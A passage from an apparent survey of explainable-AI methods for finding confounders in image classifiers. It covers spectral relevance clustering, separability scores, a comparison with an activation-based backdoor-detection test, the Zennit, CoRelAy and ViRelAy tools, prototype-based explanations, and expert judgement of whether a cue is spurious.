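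| Three neighbours | 0, 0.67, 1.2, 1.33, 1.33, 1.47 | after the first |
| Five neighbours | 0, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | after the first |

The same arithmetic applies to larger datasets. A group can be a separate piece of the graph only if it has more than *k* members, because otherwise each member has at least one neighbour outside the group. With *k* = 10, the smallest separate piece has 11 maps, about 0.8% of an ImageNet class. In a group of five similar maps, at least six of each map's ten nearest neighbours are outside the group. The finding that using more than 10 neighbours makes little difference on ImageNet may therefore not hold for very rare errors. An auditor looking for these could try several values of *k*, including some small enough to split the main group.

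### The number of eigenvectors and the final grouping

The standard algorithm uses as many eigenvectors as there are clusters to find. Anders and colleagues instead computed 32 for each ImageNet class. This takes about one-fortieth of the computation needed for all 1,300, since the work grows with *qn*² for *q* eigenvectors and with *n*³ for the full set. It also allows for several small clusters without requiring the auditor to fix their number beforehand.

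Using too many eigenvectors can hide the clusters. In the six-map example, the eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1.5 describe differences within a triangle, such as the one between maps 1 and 2. If the auditor used all six eigenvectors, every map would be exactly √2 away from every other, and the embedding would show no clusters. This is true of any dataset, because the rows of a complete set of eigenvectors are at right angles to one another and have length 1. According to Delzer and Bender, however, a small number of eigenvectors may isolate a single dominant confounder but not be enough for a complex one made up of several features.

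The last step, clustering the rows, can also fail. Delzer and Bender tried four algorithms: k-means, agglomerative clustering (which repeatedly merges the most similar groups), and DBSCAN and HDBSCAN, which look for dense regions. The clusters almost never matched the true groups well enough to be usable, although DBSCAN's occasionally did. The researchers had more success drawing the boundaries by hand on a two-dimensional plot.

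They suspect the extreme differences in group size were the cause. In one class of their Squares dataset, 490 images followed the usual link between brightness and class and only ten broke it. K-means minimises the total squared distance between points and the centres of their clusters. If the 490 points form a bell-shaped cloud, splitting that cloud in half reduces the total more than separating the ten, unless the ten are at least roughly six standard deviations away. An auditor who asks k-means for two clusters may therefore get two halves of the majority. Asking for more clusters can help, but someone then has to recognise which ones belong together.

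### Distances that ignore position

All these steps depend on the distance used to find neighbours. Euclidean distance can place images far apart when their shared cue appears in different positions, so Anders and colleagues considered two alternatives that compare the shape of the relevance.

The Wasserstein distance between two relevance maps is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving relevance, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. If a tag moves by 200 pixels, the work is 40 times as much as if it moves by 5.

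The Gromov-Wasserstein distance ignores absolute position altogether. It compares the distances between points within one map with the distances between points within the other:

GW² = min over *T* of Σ (*d*ᵢₖ − *d*′ⱼₗ)² *T*ᵢⱼ *T*ₖₗ.

Here *d*ᵢₖ is the distance between points *i* and *k* in the first map, *d*′ⱼₗ is the distance between points *j* and *l* in the second, and *T*ᵢⱼ is the amount of relevance at *i* matched with *j*. Suppose a map has equal relevance at three points that are 3, 4 and 5 pixels apart. Its distance is zero to a map with the same triangle moved to a different corner, rotated or mirrored, but greater than zero to a map whose triangle has sides of 6, 8 and 10 pixels.

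With this distance, SpRAy grouped complicated shapes regardless of where they appeared. In one cluster of great grey owls, the relevance was on the face and the outline of the head, and in clusters of ring-necked snakes, it was on the head and the brightly coloured neck. But Anders and colleagues found it much harder to see what the members of these clusters had in common than with Euclidean distance, where the relevance is visibly in the same place. They went back to Euclidean distance for the rest of their study.

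Their later findings reflect this choice. They include confounders with a fixed position: a watermark at the bottom left of garbage truck photographs, rounded corners in photographs of stoles, and a grey border around photographs of mountain bikes. Moving confounders may have been rarer in ImageNet, or the method may have missed them. Searching for the best matching *T* also takes much more computation, because each pair of images requires its own search and a class of 1,300 images has 844,350 pairs.

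The software documentation page *SpRAy (Heatmap Clustering)* lists cosine similarity and the exponential weighting above, and recommends starting with cosine. It also advises against using SpRAy when heatmaps are very noisy or poorly aligned across samples. Neither measure solves the problem of moving cues.

### Other ways to combine attributions

SpRAy is one of several ways to summarise many attributions. Another, the selection rule in *Why Should I Trust You?*, picks representative explanations but does not assign the rest to groups. It also depends on each explanation using only a few features. In the example, all six maps have some relevance on both the horse and the tag, so any one map covers both features and a second adds no coverage. If the auditor first set shares below 0.3 to zero, the rule would pick one map from each triple.

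*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim et al., 2019) proposes Global Attribution Mapping, which clusters attributions. The method treats each attribution as a ranking of features by importance and measures the distance between rankings, giving more weight to the important features. It then groups the attributions with k-medoids, which is similar to k-means but uses one of the actual attributions as the centre of each cluster. This central attribution serves as the explanation for the cluster, and the cluster's size measures how widely the explanation applies.

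Rankings make sense for a table of data with a few columns, such as income, debt and age. If income matters most and age least for two loan applicants, their rankings are similar even if the scores differ in size. Rankings are less suitable for images. A map with 400 cells may have relevance in only 20 of them, and the order of the other 380 is mostly noise. Rankings also discard the size of the differences between scores, so a map with 60% of its relevance on the horse can have the same ranking as one with 90%.

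*From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg et al., 2020) clusters Shapley values for models built from decision trees. Clustering raw medical records requires deciding how many years of age should count as much as ten points of blood pressure. Shapley values avoid this problem because they are all in the units of the model's output. If age adds 0.3 to one patient's predicted risk score and blood pressure adds 0.3 to another's, the two contributions are equally large. Features that the model ignores have values near zero and hardly affect the clustering.

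LRP scores share this advantage with Shapley values because they are also in the units of the output. The main difference is in the data, since a blood pressure column means the same thing for every patient, while the same cell can show different things in different photographs.

### Checking whether the clusters are stable

Von Luxburg warns that spectral clustering can be quite sensitive to the graph and its parameters, and that the rules for choosing them have no firm theoretical basis. The algorithm also returns as many clusters as the user requests, whether or not the data contain any. An auditor therefore needs a way to check whether a group is robust or only a result of the chosen settings.

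Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, use repeated clustering for this. Their method fits a separate linear model for each case, guided by a more complex model's predictions. Each linear model's coefficients show how the prediction changes with each feature among similar cases. These coefficients are not attributions of the complex model, but clustering them poses the same problem, because clustering once may produce groups that another fit would not.

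In one example, the researchers predicted the fuel economy of 157 test cars from eight features. They first clustered the 157 lists of coefficients with k-means and chose three clusters using the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. They then refitted all the models 100 times with a little random noise and clustered the results of each round into three groups. For every pair of cars, they computed the share of the 100 rounds in which both were in the same group:

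*C*ᵢⱼ = (rounds in which *i* and *j* are together) / 100.

Finally, they used these shares as similarities and clustered the cars again. The three resulting groups differed in which features mattered. The number of cylinders helped predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars, and engine displacement helped among the most efficient.

Too little noise makes any clustering look stable, and too much destroys real groups. Craig and colleagues used the largest amount that kept the median prediction error within 5% of its original value. They also prove that small changes in the training data have a limited effect on how often the linear models select each feature. The proof does not cover the clusters, so the evidence for their stability is only empirical.

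Single explanations can be very unstable. In a study of breast cancer samples with 17,322 gene measurements, the median linear model used 94 genes, but typically only 15 of them remained in more than 90% of the refits. Clustering the 94 coefficients from a single fit could therefore group patients partly by which genes were selected by chance.

An auditor could apply the same idea to SpRAy by varying the number of neighbours, the number of eigenvectors or the sample of images. The attributions can stay the same, so each repetition takes fairly little compute. In the example of six maps with one joining link, maps 1 and 2 share a cluster in all four versions above (the maximum rule, the averaging rule, σ = 1 and σ = 0.1), maps 2 and 3 in three, and maps 3 and 4 in one. This suggests that maps 1 and 2 belong together, whereas the place of map 3 depends on the settings. The share of versions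 in which a pair falls together is more informative than the final clusters, which can look equally definite whether or not the grouping depends on the settings. These shares also need a baseline, because assigning maps at random to three equal groups would put any given pair together about a third of the time.

A stable cluster doesn't necessarily represent the confounder of interest. In Delzer and Bender's breast cancer data, SpRAy grouped some images by a black bar across part of the picture rather than by the hospital's colour cast. The bar appeared in a few images from one hospital and, by chance, only in those of healthy tissue. In face photographs labelled by hair colour, with gender as the intended confounder, the embedding often grouped the images by background colour. Both patterns came from visible image features and could well survive repeated clustering. They might also point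 to further confounders, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this.

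## Choosing which classes and clusters to inspect

Clustering sorts thousands of attribution maps into groups, but a large dataset still has too many groups for anyone to inspect. Dividing each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 30 clusters produces 30,000 clusters, which would take a person 500 hours to view at one minute each. Adding a second layer of the network would double the work. Lapuschkin and colleagues had only 20 classes, so they could look for an eigengap in the eigenvalues of each class. Anders and colleagues considered this too slow for ImageNet and proposed ranking the classes by a separability score, τ. The 20 highest-ranked classes would have 600 clusters, which would take about ten hours to inspect.

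The ranking assumes that a confounder will sharply split the class it appears in. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect a feature that is very descriptive of a class to produce concentrated relevance in the maps. If only some images in the class contain the feature, their maps should resemble one another and differ from the rest.

### The separability score

The score compares the distances between clusters with the spread inside them, using the coordinates of the spectral embedding. Let *μ*ₖ be the mean of cluster *k* and *μ* the mean of all the maps in the class. In their 2019 paper, Anders and colleagues define the scatter within clusters, here called *V*, and the scatter between clusters, *B*, as

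*V* = Σₖ Σₓ (*x* − *μ*ₖ)(*x* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ, where *x* runs over the maps in cluster *k*, and

*B* = Σₖ (*μ*ₖ − *μ*)(*μ*ₖ − *μ*)ᵀ.

Both are matrices because the embedding has 32 dimensions. To get a single number, the auditor projects the maps onto a line with direction *u* and computes

*J*(*u*) = *u*ᵀ*Bu* / *u*ᵀ*Vu*.

The numerator adds up the squared distances of the cluster means from the overall mean along this line. The denominator adds up the squared distances of the maps from their own cluster means along the same line. Fisher discriminant analysis finds the direction with the largest ratio. That direction, *u*, satisfies *Bu* = *λVu*, and multiplying both sides by *u*ᵀ shows that *λ* equals the ratio. The largest *λ* that solves the equation is therefore the separability of the clustering.

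For example, suppose six maps lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 and form two clusters of three. The cluster means are 1 and 9, and the overall mean is 5. The scatter between clusters is 4² + 4² = 32, the scatter within them is 4, and the ratio is 8. If the second cluster moves to 4, 5 and 6, the scatter between clusters falls to 8 and the ratio falls to 2.

The right number of clusters is usually unknown, so the researchers ran k-means with every number from 2 to 30 and averaged the 29 results:

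τ = (1/29) Σ *J*ₘₐₓ(*K*), for *K* = 2 to 30.

The table lists the seven highest and seven lowest scores in the 2019 paper.

| Highest-scoring classes | τ | Lowest-scoring classes | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 4.77 | Fountain | 0.44 |
| Stethoscope | 1.28 | Home theater | 0.44 |
| Book jacket | 1.14 | Wallet | 0.43 |
| Bottlecap | 1.13 | Thresher | 0.43 |
| Tennis ball | 1.13 | Pencil sharpener | 0.43 |
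| Clumber (a spaniel) | 1.12 | Bannister | 0.42 |
| Stole | 1.06 | Sliding door | 0.41 |

The laptop class has a cluster of computer-generated pictures of laptops in exactly the same pose. Their maps are nearly identical, which explains the extreme score. The stethoscope class has a cluster of photographs with padding along the top and bottom. The stole class has one cluster with digitally rounded corners and another with a wooden mannequin head. The researchers found no clear groups in a plot of the sliding door class.

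This version of the formula weights all clusters equally in *B*. Textbook versions usually weight each cluster by its number of members, which makes a large difference for rare cues. Suppose ten of 1,300 maps form a cluster at a distance *d* from the rest. The scatter between clusters is then 0.98*d*², compared with 0.5*d*² for two equal halves at the same distance. Weighted by size, the figures would be 9.9*d*² and 325*d*², and the small cluster would be easy to miss. The unweighted formula therefore suits a search for confounders that affect only a few images.

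Cutting the maps into more clusters raises the ratio even when the maps have no structure. For *n* maps spaced evenly along a line and cut into *K* equal segments, the ratio is about (*K*³ − *K*)/*n*, which is 6/*n* for two segments and 26,970/*n* for 30. The increase is probably slower in 32 dimensions, but clusterings with many clusters may still dominate the average. This could be why the lowest scores are all close to 0.4 rather than zero.

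The score also depends on the number of maps. A class with 650 maps would score twice as high as one with 1,300 maps and the same pattern, because *V* adds up over all the maps and *B* does not. The score is therefore better for ranking classes of similar size than for setting a single threshold for every dataset.

### A test with coloured digits

To test whether τ detects confounders, a researcher needs models whose reliance on a confounder is known. Anders and colleagues created such models with MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They coloured 20% of the images of one digit and left the rest of the dataset white, so a network could use the colour as a shortcut to recognise that digit.

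All the models had an accuracy of about 99% on test images with the same proportion of coloured digits. When the researchers coloured every test image, some models did almost as well as before, but others fell to as little as 10%, roughly what a model would get by giving the same answer for every image. So models with nearly the same ordinary accuracy ranged from almost ignoring the colour to relying on it completely.

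The separability score τ did not always reflect this difference. When the coloured digit was 8, the model used the colour, but τ was close to zero. When it was 1, τ was high, but colouring the other digits caused few misclassifications. The score can therefore be low when the model relies on a confounder and high when the model hardly uses the suspected feature.

The size of the group is unlikely to explain the miss, since a fifth of the class had the colour. People write an 8 in many ways, so differences in shape may have obscured the difference in colour. The false alarm may have come from LRP, which assigns no relevance to zeros. A pure red digit has zeros in the green and blue channels, so its map can differ from that of a white digit even if the network treats both alike. The cluster would then reflect a difference in the images and not in what the model relies on.

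### A check on ImageNet

Nobody has a complete list of the confounders in ImageNet, so Anders and colleagues judged 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest τ scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. High scores did point to confounders, so an auditor can use τ to decide which classes to inspect first, but a low score does not rule confounders out.

The ground truth for this check was subjective because it consisted of the researchers' own opinions about what counts as a confounder. For example, the laptop class, the most separable in ImageNet, is a debatable case. The researchers treat the lid of the rendered laptops as a Clever Hans feature because the model responds to one fixed outline. Someone else could argue that the lid is part of a laptop and that the real problem is a set of near-duplicate pictures.

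Hand judgements are also likely to miss more confounders in low-scoring classes, which would make τ look more reliable than it is. A shared cue is easy to notice when a class has a tight cluster of similar maps, but harder to find when the maps look different.

A sample that includes all the classes with the highest and lowest scores may exaggerate how well τ would sort ordinary classes, because the extremes are the easiest to tell apart. The 63 random classes are more representative, but a sample of this size can measure the share of classes with confounders only to within about 12 percentage points in the worst case.

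A high score also doesn't mean that the confounder has a strong effect. The stole class has one of the seven highest scores, but adding its rounded corners to other photographs barely changed the model's predictions. Two puzzle patterns from the jigsaw puzzle class, which is not among the seven, changed them drastically.

### Why an outlier test on activations is not enough

Looking for unusual activations may be simpler than using attributions. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced a test of this kind to protect models from deliberate tampering. In a backdoor attack, someone adds images to the training data that have a false label and a small mark called a trigger. The model learns to give that label to any image with the trigger but behaves normally otherwise. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with 5,000 training images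 for each of ten classes, 250 altered images could make the model misclassify more than 90% of the test images that contained the trigger.

The test takes the activations *h*ᵢ of all the images with a given label at a late layer of the network. It subtracts their mean *h̄* and finds the direction *v* in which they vary most. Each image then gets the outlier score

*s*ᵢ = ((*h*ᵢ − *h̄*) · *v*)².

The user removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a later defence against backdoors, uses this projection without squaring it.

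Tran and colleagues prove that the test separates the altered images from the clean ones when the means of the two groups are far enough apart. If the altered images make up a share ε of the class and neither group has a variance above *σ*² in any direction, it is enough that

‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² ≥ 6*σ*²/ε,

where *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the means of the two groups. For a share of 5%, this is a distance of about 11*σ*, and for 1% it is about 24*σ*. The test can also work at smaller distances, but without this guarantee.

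Anders and colleagues tried the test on CIFAR-10 with both backdoor triggers and Clever Hans confounders. They measured its success by the area under the curve, which here is the probability that a random affected image scores higher than a random unaffected one. The area was 1.0 for the triggers, a perfect separation, and about 0.5 for the confounders, no better than chance.

The difference probably comes from the labels. An aeroplane image with a trigger and the label "bird" has none of the features of a bird, so the network can fit the label only by responding strongly to the trigger. This pushes the image's activations far from those of real birds. When Tran and colleagues added such images to the bird class, the largest singular value, which measures the spread of the activations along *v*, rose from 1,194 to 1,613.

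A horse photograph with a source tag is still a correctly labeled picture of a horse, so its activations are much like those of other horse photographs, and the tag may add little to them. If so, the mean activations of tagged and untagged photographs are close together, and the direction of greatest variation is more likely to reflect ordinary differences, such as the horse's pose or the background. Tagged photographs may not be unusual in either.

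The test can fail even if a confounder changes the activations a great deal. If half of the photographs have the tag, the tagged and untagged groups are equally far from the overall mean, so squaring the distance gives them the same score and neither group stands out as an outlier. Tran and colleagues designed the test for a small number of altered images, so this limits its use for a different problem but is not a flaw in the original method.

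Attributions have an advantage here because they depend on how the activations affect the class score. If the background changes many activations but has little effect on the "horse" score, it receives little relevance, and a tag that affects the score becomes easier to see. For the same reason, an auditor who has checked a model for backdoors cannot assume it has no confounders.

### Layers, and clusters within a class

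A class can have a different score at each layer, and these scores are fairly easy to compare because the number of maps stays the same. Anders and colleagues calculated τ layer by layer for several ImageNet classes and found that simple confounders separated best in the input. The lid of the rendered laptops, for instance, occupies the same pixels in every affected picture.

In the swimming trunks class, the model relied on the male torsos in many of the photographs. Torsos vary in position, size and pose, and τ was highest at a deeper layer. A later experiment supports this result. The researchers trained a simple linear detector to recognise the torsos from the same network's activations. Its heatmaps were rather diffuse at layer 4 but highlighted only the upper bodies at layer 10.

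This agrees with the Squares experiment of Delzer and Bender, where a simple confounder was clearer at a middle layer than near the output. A few examples cannot establish a general rule, but they show that ranking classes by a single layer is risky. A ranking based only on input maps would favour confounders with a fixed position and could place a class like swimming trunks too low.

Once the auditor has chosen a class, there may still be 30 clusters to choose from. A two-dimensional plot of the embedding can help, but its appearance depends on the method used to make it. Delzer and Bender compared two common methods, t-SNE and UMAP. UMAP generally drew sharper boundaries between groups but also tended to break the majority into several pieces, which an auditor who doesn't know how many groups to expect could mistake for different strategies. The t-SNE plots were smoother, with less obvious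 boundaries, and often arranged the images along a gradient of confounder strength. Neither method was better in every case, and they had the most success when they examined several plots together.

Inspecting only the most distinct cluster would have missed the confounder in the swimming trunks class, because the torsos that exposed it formed only the third most separable cluster. A cluster can stand out because its photographs are near-duplicates or show the object from an unusual angle, and neither means that the model is using the wrong cue. Likewise, in the breast cancer images of Delzer and Bender, the black bar stood out more than the colour cast.

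Even a cluster that clearly shows torsos does not settle whether the model has made an error. Pictures of people in swimming trunks usually include their upper bodies, so the torso naturally appears with the object, unlike a watermark. Relying on the torso becomes a problem if the model is supposed to recognise the trunks themselves, for example in a shop's product photographs. Anders and colleagues therefore leave the final decision to human judgement.

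## Summarising a cluster and judging what it shows

A reviewer usually begins with a two-dimensional plot of one class. Each point represents the attribution map of one image, and maps that are similar in the spectral embedding should appear close together. The plot doesn't show why they are similar, so the reviewer opens the images behind a group of points, compares them with their heatmaps, and looks for something that the group shares and the rest of the class lacks.

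The reviewer also has to look at images of the same class from outside the cluster. If every photograph in a cluster of boats has water along the bottom, the water explains the cluster only if the other boat photographs have no water there, or if the model gives the water in them little relevance.

### A session with Zennit, CoRelAy and ViRelAy

In *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) describe three open-source programs that together cover the steps from the trained model to the display the reviewer sees. They demonstrate the programs by recreating the discovery of the source tags in the PASCAL VOC horse photographs.

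Zennit computes the attributions. It builds on PyTorch, a neural network library that computes gradients by working backwards through the layers. Zennit hooks into this backward pass and replaces the gradient at each layer with LRP relevance. The user assigns an LRP rule to each type of layer or picks a ready-made combination. Batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations, can interfere with these rules, so Zennit temporarily merges them into neighbouring layers.

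CoRelAy runs the clustering as a pipeline that the user assembles from ready-made steps, such as a distance measure, a spectral embedding and a clustering algorithm. An example in an earlier version of the paper, *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021), computes eight eigenvectors, runs k-means with many different numbers of clusters, and makes a t-SNE plot. CoRelAy can save each result with a fingerprint of the data and settings that produced it. If the user changes only the clustering, CoRelAy reuses the saved eigenvectors, which saves time when finding good settings takes many attempts.

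ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser. The reviewer picks a class, a clustering and a type of plot. The plot appears in the centre with a colour for each cluster, next to the eigenvalues and a list of clusters with their sizes. Pointing at a dot brings up its image, and selecting a group of dots fills a strip at the bottom with examples. The strip can show photographs, heatmaps, or heatmaps laid over grey versions of the photographs. The reviewer can share the current view as a link so that a colleague sees the same points.

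In the demonstration, Anders and colleagues first compared the classes. The plot for birds was one fairly even cloud, while the plot for horses had several small groups below the main one. They selected a drop-shaped group and found a copyright notice at the bottom of the photographs. At this point they knew only that the images had something in common. They then switched to the overlay, which suits coarse heatmaps because it shows what lies under each bright patch. Most of the relevance was on the notice. According to the earlier version, parts of the horse had negative relevance, so they counted against the class "horse". Each of the other small groups had a slightly different notice.

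The earlier version of the paper takes the even cloud in the bird plot as a sign that the classifier learned a coherent and robust strategy. The 2026 version says only that the attributions are broadly similar, which is the safer reading because a flawed model's attributions can also form a single cluster.

The demonstration retraces a known finding, so it shows how the tools work but not how likely a newcomer would be to find the tag. Anders and colleagues also tested the software with a confounder they had planted. They trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, adding a grey box of 2 by 2 pixels to the top left corner of half the training images of one class. When the box was added to test images of the other class, these networks were consistently less accurate than networks trained on clean data, which confirms that they relied on the box. The separability score τ rose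 considerably for some pairs but not for all. A box in a fixed position in half the images should be an easy case, so the pairs without a considerable rise are another reason not to skip classes with low scores.

### Reading the plot

The spectral embedding has too many dimensions to plot, so the auditor needs a method such as t-SNE or UMAP to reduce it to two. t-SNE converts the distances from each point into probabilities that the other points are its neighbours, then arranges the points in two dimensions so that these probabilities change as little as possible. UMAP builds a network of nearest neighbours and places linked points close together. Both methods preserve neighbourhoods better than long distances, so the size of a group on the plot and the gap between two groups mean little.

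Each method has a setting for the size of the neighbourhood. In t-SNE it is the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point. Delzer and Bender got their best plots with a perplexity of 10 to 70 in t-SNE and 5 to 60 neighbours in UMAP. Groups that were clearly separate in one plot were usually separate in the others. In their smallest groups, only ten images broke the usual link between confounder and class. At a perplexity of 50, most of the neighbours of each such image must come from the majority, which could pull the ten into the majority's cluster. An auditor looking for rare errors should therefore include some plots with small neighbourhoods.

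t-SNE shows smoother transitions than UMAP, which suits a cue that varies gradually. In the Squares dataset, background brightness varies continuously from 0 to 1. The researchers label backgrounds below 0.5 as dark, although backgrounds of 0.49 and 0.51 look almost the same. If two groups have a sharp boundary in the UMAP plot but merge smoothly in the t-SNE plot, the reviewer should compare images from both sides of the boundary before treating the groups as different.

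### Boundaries drawn by hand

Delzer and Bender tried four clustering algorithms. Only DBSCAN produced usable groups, and only occasionally. They had more success outlining groups by hand in ViRelAy. DBSCAN joins points that have enough neighbours within a fixed radius, so it does not need the number of clusters in advance and can in principle separate ten tightly packed points from a cloud of 490.

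For example, ten of the 500 images in the bright-square class have the unusual kind of background. The researchers outlined a group of 11 images that included nine of these ten. On the same plot, DBSCAN came close to this result, while the other three algorithms divided the points in quite different places.

However, the person had more information than the algorithms. K-means and the other algorithms receive only the coordinates of the points, whereas someone using ViRelAy can look at the images and see that one side of a cloud has darker backgrounds. Delzer and Bender also knew which feature they were looking for. The hand-drawn boundaries may therefore have succeeded more because the person could see the images than because people are better at seeing clusters. A fairer comparison would have a person draw the boundaries without seeing the images or knowing the confounder.

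### Prototypes and outliers

A cluster can have hundreds of members, and the reviewer has to choose which to open. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, select both typical and unusual cases with a method they call prototypical concept-based explanations. They treat each channel in a chosen layer as a concept and compute its relevance for every training image of a class. This gives each image a list of relevances, *ν*. They then describe the whole class as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions:

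*p*(*ν*) = Σᵢ *λ*ᵢ *N*(*ν*; *μ*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ).

Here *μ*ᵢ is the centre of distribution *i*, the covariance matrix *C*ᵢ describes its spread, and *λ*ᵢ is its share of the mixture. Each centre is a prototype, a typical way of recognising the class. Because a centre is a list of average relevances rather than an image, the reviewer sees the training image closest to it. The method also provides example images showing what each important channel responds to, and a CRP heatmap showing where that channel matters.

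Subtracting a prototype from an image's relevances shows what is unusual about the image. Suppose a flamingo prototype has relevances of 4 for feathers, 5 for red and 1 for water, and a photograph has 4, 2 and 4. The differences are 0, −3 and +3, so the model relied less on red than usual and more on water. The covariance matrix shows how large such differences typically are. If the relevance of red has a standard deviation of 1 and that of water 3, the photograph is three standard deviations below the prototype for red but only one above it for water. Images with a very low *p*(*ν*) are outliers.

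The "carton" class of ImageNet shows why a reviewer needs to examine both the prototype and the outliers to avoid missing problems. The prototype's most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark that covers the whole image. Far from the prototype, Dreyer and colleagues found a cluster of photographs of cats sitting in cartons, where the model used cat features as evidence for a carton.

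Pahde and colleagues had a similar problem with medical data. They added a timestamp to some images of the digestive tract and static noise to some heart recordings. These cues were so dominant that they did not always show up clearly as outliers in a search for unusual channels, and the researchers recommend prototypes for such cases. The common advice to start with small, isolated clusters, which Anders and colleagues also give, therefore suits rare confounders better than common ones.

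Prototypes can also reveal mistakes in the data. Dreyer and colleagues found prototypes showing tigers in the "tiger cat" class and buses in the "passenger car" class, which is meant for railway carriages. Another prototype showed that the model relied on blur to recognise the "Windsor tie" class, because many of that class's training images have a low resolution. Wrong labels need correcting, whereas reliance on a cue like blur calls for changes to the data or the model.

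To test how well the prototypes separate different strategies, the researchers took groups of eight related animal classes, such as types of cat, and fitted one prototype per class. They then assigned new images to the most likely prototype. With LRP relevances, between 56% and 71% of the images went to the right class, depending on the network. With the maximum activation of each channel, 28% to 40% did, and guessing would give 12.5%. This is good evidence for using relevances, but because the strategies in the test were known classes, it does not show how many unknown confounders a reviewer would find.

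Using more prototypes makes the description finer, and the cats in cartons eventually get a prototype of their own, but fitting the prototypes to different parts of the data gives less consistent results. The spread is particularly hard to estimate from few images. For 512 channels, a full covariance matrix has 131,328 separate entries, and an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images. A confounder in ten images is therefore more likely to appear among the outliers than to get a reliable prototype.

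### Descriptions written by a model

A language model could describe a cluster's common features. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses generated descriptions to look for unexpected associations in models that link images and text. One model writes a caption for every image, and another extracts the objects, properties and settings from the captions. A clustering step merges different names for the same thing, such as "television" and "tv". Each image then has a yes-or-no label for every item.

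*SPELUNKA* groups the words from captions and does not use attributions, but an auditor could apply the same labels to a cluster of attribution maps. Suppose the captions mention a line of text in 27 of the 30 images in a cluster (90%) and in 12 of the 250 other images of the class (about 5%). Text would then go to the top of the list of possible explanations. Using these labels would also automate the comparison with the rest of the class.

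The model under study may rely on something in the images that the captions don't describe, though, and the captions are likely to leave out features a person would hardly mention, such as a slight colour cast in a microscope image. A list of words can give the reviewer ideas, but the reviewer still has to check them against the heatmaps.

### Deciding whether a cue is legitimate

Once the reviewer knows what the members of a cluster share, someone has to decide whether the model should use it. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) describes a simple procedure for everyday photographs. The researchers looked at heatmaps for five random images per class, consulted sources such as Wikipedia, and asked ChatGPT for advice. They then marked each feature "yes", "no" or "unsure" for whether it belonged to the main object, and counted every feature marked "no" as spurious.

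This rule works for a copyright notice, but it can fail when a feature of the object is itself the confounder. The size of an ovarian follicle, for example, is a feature of the follicle but not a valid sign of its maturity. In chest X-rays, Pahde and colleagues treat pacemakers as a confounder for an enlarged heart, because pacemakers are more common in patients with the condition. A pacemaker is medically meaningful and sits inside the patient's body, so someone without medical knowledge might accept it as a reasonable cue, but it does not show how large the heart is.

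An unusual cluster can also reflect valid reasoning that the model rarely uses. For example, a rare form of a disease may produce maps unlike any others in the class. Pahde and colleagues therefore want domain experts to judge the clusters, ideally together with the model's developers. They also point out that the same feature can be valid for one class and spurious for another. Cat features are good evidence for "tiger cat" but poor evidence for "carton", so experts have to judge each feature in relation to a specific class.

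Whether a cluster shows an error also depends on the model's purpose, as with the torsos in the swimming trunks class. A pacemaker is useful evidence if the model is meant to find patients who probably have an enlarged heart, but relying on it is a shortcut if the model is meant to measure the heart. Reviewers should decide which features are acceptable for the model's purpose before they look at the clusters, because it is tempting to justify whatever the model turns out to do.

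### Clusters formed by an unexpected cue

The cue behind a cluster may be one nobody was looking for. One such cue was a black bar in Delzer and Bender's breast cancer images, which appeared only in images of healthy tissue from one hospital.

This coincidence is not very surprising, because 490 of the 500 images from that hospital showed healthy tissue in the most biased version of the data. If ten of the 500 had a bar, the chance that all ten showed healthy tissue would be about 82%. When almost all the images from one source belong to the same class, any rare feature of that source is likely to become a marker of the class. The bar may therefore have been a second confounder.

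The results for the two classes support the idea that the bar interfered with the clustering. Delzer and Bender found no usable grouping by hospital among the images of healthy tissue, where the bars appeared. Among the images of cancer, which had no bars, they outlined a group of 11 images, eight of which came from the rarer hospital. In a case like this, the auditor could set aside the images with bars and repeat the clustering to look for other groups.

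The cluster alone does not show that the network used the bar as evidence. A bar hides part of the tissue, so the relevance has to fall elsewhere, and this could make the maps look alike even if the network ignored the bar. Positive relevance on the bar in the map for "healthy" would be a stronger sign that the network used it.

The face photographs formed groups by background colour, although the intended confounder was gender. The network can recognise gender only from a mixture of simpler features, such as beards, hairstyles and makeup, which may affect the maps in many ways, whereas the background is a single simple property that covers a large area. Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour also correlated with hair colour in their sample. A reviewer could check this by counting how often each background appears with blond hair, which would at least show whether learning the background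 could have helped the network.

### Finding a confounder without knowing it

Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not know the confounder could have reproduced their groups. They tried different layers, numbers of eigenvectors, ways of preparing the attributions and plot settings. Even a modest search, with four layers, four numbers of eigenvectors, three kinds of preparation and six plots for each combination, produces 288 plots for a single class. A reviewer who does not know which confounder to look for might well stop at the first clear cluster, which in the breast cancer images could be the black bar.

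Even when they knew the confounder, Delzer and Bender found no usable groups in three of their nine datasets, including both versions of the hair colour data. These conditions were difficult because there were very few exceptions in a class and the confounders were often subtle or gradual.

But reviewers have also found confounders in ImageNet that nobody had planted, such as the cats in cartons and, in the earlier study by Anders and colleagues, the rounded corners in photographs of stoles. Both are easy to recognise once the images are side by side. These finds show that clustering can lead a reviewer to an unknown cue, but they give no success rate, because nobody knows how many cues the reviewers missed. A blind test could measure that rate. One team would plant confounders of varying subtlety, and reviewers who did not know what had been planted would have a fixed amount of time to look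 for them in the plots and images.

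## Applying one judgement to every instance in a cluster

Once an expert has judged a cluster, the auditor can apply that judgement to every image in it. This step, called label transfer, turns an observation about a model into a list of affected images, which the auditor needs in order to correct the data or the model.

The judgement is usually a confounder label, which records whether an image contains the suspected feature. The class label and the confounder label together make up the group label. In Delzer and Bender's breast cancer data, for example, two diagnoses and two hospitals give four groups. The minority groups are the two with the less common pairings of hospital and diagnosis.

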